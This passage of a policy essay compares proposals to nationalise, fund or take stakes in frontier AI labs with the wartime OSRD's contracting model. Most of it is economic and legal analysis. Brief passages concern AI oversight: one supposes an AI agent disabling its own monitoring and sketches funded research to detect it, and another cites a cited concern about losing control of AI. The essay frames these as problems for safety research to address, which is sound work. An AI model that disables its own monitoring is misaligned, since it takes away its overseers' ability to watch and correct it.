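In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The best argument for such a programme is that a state can provide land, electricity and protection from foreign spies on a scale no company can. Jake Kwon, an Army general, and Benjamin Jensen make this argument in CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. The Army built whole towns for the original Manhattan Project in under two years, and Kwon and Jensen want it to help build data centres and guard them against infiltration. But they also think AI relies on known mathematics and model designs, so it needs a large network of companies more than a secluded group of scientists. Under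 that approach, most of the research would stay where it is now.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a bigger change. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. He doubts that any company can protect its models from Chinese intelligence without vetting, monitoring and physical security that only a government can supply. He also wants an elected government, rather than a chief executive, to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon, and he thinks competing companies will not slow down when safety requires it. The espionage argument is the strongest because it requires only that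 officials keep secrets better than companies do. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would handle the safety problems well.

His project could go ahead without literal nationalisation. The labs might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud computing companies. He points out that either arrangement would be unusually private for such a dangerous technology, since companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one.

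*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies pool their money to build very large computing clusters and train the most advanced models there. Allies would also contribute capabilities the United States lacks, such as those of the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that dominate parts of chip production. The leading AI companies are already investing tens of billions of dollars, and Belfield thinks the government would rather add to that investment than replace it. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, whose foreign partners get technology, subcontracts and early deliveries according to what they contribute. He concedes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

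Belfield ranks this partnership against private projects and a purely American government project, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private projects | US government project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race with rivals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
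| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are his own judgement, and he does not claim that they settle the question. If every quality counts equally, the partnership scores 10 and the other two score 16 each, so the table does not generally favor a government project over private ones. A reader who worries most about theft would still choose the government project, while one who doubts that allies could agree in time would stay with the companies.

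Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that, in fairness, the public should share the companies' profits and have a say in what they do, because they trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. A seven-member commission would vote those shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

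Fortune (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass and noted that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable, so there were no profits to distribute yet. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. Smaller public stakes have wider support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes the president calling a partnership with the companies "a beautiful thing". OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). But shares alone would not give the state a research programme. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision, but it would still depend on the company's managers and researchers to carry out a different one.

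In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take AI companies without paying. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction and argues that private owners of such a weapon challenge the public's sovereignty. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, which is a poor fit because it mainly lets the president put government orders first and direct scarce supplies. Its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Even Roosevelt's wartime plant seizures did not transfer ownership to the government.

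In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full government ownership and public stakes in AI companies. He would deal with AI's harms through general taxes and regulations instead. His best argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will succeed, and competition between companies reveals it. Officials who owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies and designs to support. The OSRD's experience supports part of this argument. It paid five companies to develop tubes for the proximity fuze, and only one produced them reliably in the numbers needed. But a public agency arranged that competition, so state direction does not have to mean committing to a single design.

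### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Gibbons accepts that nuclear weapons and AI both place enormous responsibility on a few individuals. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few companies decide when to release powerful models. But the harm from a released model comes later, from the many people who misuse it, and no government has ever offered nuclear weapons to the public. Rules for controlling a launch decision are therefore little help in controlling a product with millions of users.

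The main difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is economic, in the historian Adam Tooze's view (*Against historic normalization*, 2026). Cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Caixin's Chinese version (2026) adds that the AI threat came out of the private sector, from the technology and business of search engines and advertising. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) cites a projection that investment in AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6 per cent of US economic output a year. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project at about 0.4 per cent a year, so projected AI investment is about nine times as large relative to the economy. A president who stopped or disrupted the AI boom would risk a recession, which Roosevelt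 did not have to consider.

Chessen and Martell would model a national AI programme on the Apollo moon landings, which cost a similar share of output but were civilian and public. They argue that AI has uses across the economy, and that a secret military programme would destroy the public trust those uses depend on. But Apollo had one clear goal, whereas their programme would cover education, health care, energy and much else.

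Some critics consider the choice between contracts and state control secondary. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI grows in military and economic importance. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a US national project and today's light regulation. They want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. If they are right, mobilizing the labs more efficiently would make matters worse.

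### How the labs differ from the OSRD's contractors

The clearest difference from the wartime model is who pays. *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), by the technology and national security think tank SCSP, puts the OSRD's $536 million at more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Anthropic alone has roughly 100 times as much, $895.4 billion, in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing.

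The ratio is only a rough guide to scale, because it compares money the OSRD had already spent on research with money Anthropic has promised to pay. Much of the computing will also serve customers rather than research. Revenue gives a more cautious comparison. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, nearly twice the OSRD's lifetime spending in 2022 dollars. At about $185 million a day, the company earns the $200 million ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement in little more than a day. A late federal payment threatened salaries for radar work at MIT in 1941, but a similar delay would have little effect on a lab of Anthropic's size.

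Anthropic also made an operating loss that quarter, so it still depends on investors. If those investors lost confidence, a lab with commitments on this scale might need public money, and the government could ask for shares in return. The government could then gain control of a lab through a financial crisis, without a military emergency.

The closest similarity is that the talent works outside the government. This was true of most of the people Bush needed in 1940, and Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, says it is true of AI expertise today. But Bush had to gather physicists from dozens of universities, whereas a few companies have already assembled the leading AI researchers. The government would therefore have much more reason to bargain with those companies than to create another central laboratory. Robert Patterson's wartime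 warning that the state cannot compel productive research still applies, because a government that took over a lab could not stop its best people from resigning.

The OSRD and the armed services chose the problems and let contractors choose the methods. AI labs choose both for their own models, mainly with customers and competitors in mind. The government can pay a lab to adapt a model for the Navy, but it did not choose to have the model built.

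Secrecy is a greater concern for AI than it was for radar. To copy a captured proximity fuze, Germany would have had to take it apart and learn to manufacture it. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, needs only enough chips to run it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, who are easier to keep out than a foreign state.

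The wartime patent clauses would also be less useful for AI models, because of the weights. Under the long form, the Army's free licence let it hire any competent factory to make a contractor's vacuum tube. A similar licence for an AI model would be of little use without a copy of the weights, the chips to run them, and people who know how to modify them. Labs keep their weights secret, so a government that wanted independence from its supplier would have to negotiate for a copy of the weights, later versions, and the right to retrain them. The OSRD's option to buy "reproduction rights" is a closer precedent for such an agreement than either of its main patent clauses.

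The Allied armed forces were the only customers for most of the OSRD's weapons. AI labs sell to businesses and the public, so the government cannot determine what they make just by placing orders. A government takeover would also disrupt the labs' other customers, who rely on their products.

Everyone expected the war to end, and Bush planned to close the OSRD afterwards. Rivalry with China over AI has no agreed endpoint, so labs that accepted emergency controls could not count on regaining their independence. Giving a new agency a fixed term would be only a limited safeguard, since the armed services continued much of the OSRD's weapons research after it closed.

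### Radar, penicillin or fission

The OSRD's own programmes suggest three different futures for the labs.

| Wartime case | What shaped the government's role | What it would predict for AI labs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | The government paid for the research and bought the equipment | Labs stay private but do much more research on military problems | Government contracts pay for a large share of a lab's research |
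| Penicillin | Companies paid for most of their own plants and expected civilian sales | The government trades scarce resources and legal protection for cooperation, and labs protect their best secrets | Priority access to chips or power, and antitrust waivers for sharing safety findings |
| Fission | Bomb material had no private buyers, and civilian reactors could also produce it | The state owns or licenses the most dangerous models, and labs operate them | Officials classify training methods, and Congress restricts who may possess certain models |

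The wartime penicillin program is the closest match to the situation in December 2026. The labs pay for their own models and have plenty of private customers. Several also let the government test new models for free, much as drug companies signed unfunded contracts. If the comparison holds, labs will cooperate most where little money is at stake, such as in testing for biological weapons risks, and least on the training methods that give them an advantage. The radar program is more like the Pentagon's prototype agreements, but these pay for a tiny part of what the labs do.

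The government made two decisions about fission for different reasons. It brought in the Army partly because fission lacked private buyers, whereas investors are already paying for AI's data centres and customers are buying the service. It created the 1946 monopoly mainly because of the overlap between civilian nuclear power and bombs. AI is closer to that situation, because a model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Thierer's article for the R Street Institute notes that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. If AI follows fission, the government is more likely to restrict who may own advanced models than to have the Army build data centres.

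It is unclear how well a monopoly would work. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This could make advanced chips easier to control than nuclear equipment. But Chessen and Martell describe the worldwide spread of AI knowledge since 2017 as irreversible, and copying a finished model requires no new supply of a material like uranium ore.

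Some developments would fit more than one case. Labs might accept more government testing as part of a penicillin-style bargain, or as a first step towards licensing. Rising costs would also be ambiguous while private investors kept paying. It would be a clearer sign if labs permanently stopped selling their best models to the public and only the government could buy them, because that would remove the private market that now separates AI from the bomb project of 1942. A short delay while companies repair the flaws a model has found would leave that market in place.

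### Contracts for safety and security research

The OSRD's methods look more useful for research that the labs have little commercial reason to do. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that annoy customers, but to spend too little on understanding unexpected abilities, stopping theft by foreign states, and preventing failures among many interacting AI agents. Research contracts would suit this work because its findings are hard to predict.

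He proposes a consortium led by the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Companies would contribute computing and access to their models. In return they would get help from government-funded researchers, early access to the results and full commercial rights, while the government could use the results for any of its purposes. These terms resemble the OSRD's long form, except that the government's licence would also cover civilian agencies, which companies refused to accept in 1941. They may object less now, because a method for detecting deception is probably worth less commercially than a new vacuum tube was to a radio company.

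Suppose an agency wants a reliable way to detect when an AI agent is disabling its own monitoring. It could pay three universities and a security company for a year's work, let each choose its method, and cover a lab's costs of giving them access to a suitable model. Each contractor would report both its successes and failures. An independent tester would then try the best methods on models the researchers had never seen, much as the Navy insisted on testing fuzes that factory workers had assembled.

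Money is less of an obstacle here. Kraprayoon estimates that a fellowship programme for early-career researchers, including small grants, would cost about $40 million a year. Spread over five years, the OSRD's $9 billion would be $1.8 billion a year, or 45 times as much. Anthropic takes in $1.8 billion in about ten days, but that would be a very large annual budget for a small research field.

The agency would also need to seek out recruits. *Industrializing a small field* criticizes AI safety funders for mostly waiting for applications, and urges them to approach experts in neighbouring fields as Bush did. The NDRC recruited Werner Bachmann this way to work on explosives. The essay gives the example of Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, cryptographers who developed a framework for dealing with opponents who will cheat only if they think they can avoid detection. Researchers now use the framework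 to study how countries could verify agreements on AI, but the essay found no public sign that safety funders had asked either man to do more.

Such contracts would still depend on the labs for access to the most capable models. The malaria programme similarly depended on companies for compounds. It attracted more of them by letting companies keep some information confidential, but this slowed learning. A lab paid to study its own model would also have an interest in reassuring results, so the government would need independent researchers with the same access. Safety is also harder to measure than a fuze's reliability, which the Navy could test by counting how many shells burst near the water, because no test can cover every situation a general-purpose model will encounter.

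### What the OSRD can add to a forecast

The US government mobilized private research through the OSRD during a total war without taking over the institutions that did the research, so a strategic technology does not have to lead to a takeover. But the OSRD is a single case from a different political and economic setting, so we can't infer from it how likely a takeover of AI labs is.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from a few observations, illustrates the problem:

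estimated probability = (takeovers + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The answer depends on what counts as a case and whether the Army's control of fission research counts as a takeover even though no company lost its business.

| What counts as a case | Cases | Takeovers | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole OSRD | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Radar, the fuze, medicine and fission, counting the Army's role as a takeover | 4 | 1 | 33% |
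| The same four, without counting it | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Every contract, counting those for fission as takeovers | 2,500 | 100 | 4% |

None of these estimates is a sensible forecast for AI. The formula assumes the cases are independent and alike, but the same few men made most of the decisions during the same war. The estimates also lack a time limit, which a useful forecast needs.

A forecast also has to define what counts as "nationalisation", because a single probability would hide the differences between its forms. Aschenbrenner's joint venture, Sanders's half share, a temporary seizure and a legal monopoly would each give the state a different kind of control, and one could happen without the others. During and just after the war, the United States used research contracts, plant seizures and a state monopoly in different fields.

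The wartime record helps identify conditions to watch, such as the loss of private customers or a danger that the government cannot separate from civilian use, but it gives little guidance on how today's officials will respond to them. Pete Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic is better evidence of officials' willingness to compel a lab. The law has also changed since the OSRD closed. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

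Today's contracts and voluntary agreements with AI labs do not rule out tighter control later. Fission research went from a small contract programme in the summer of 1941 to a state monopoly five years later.
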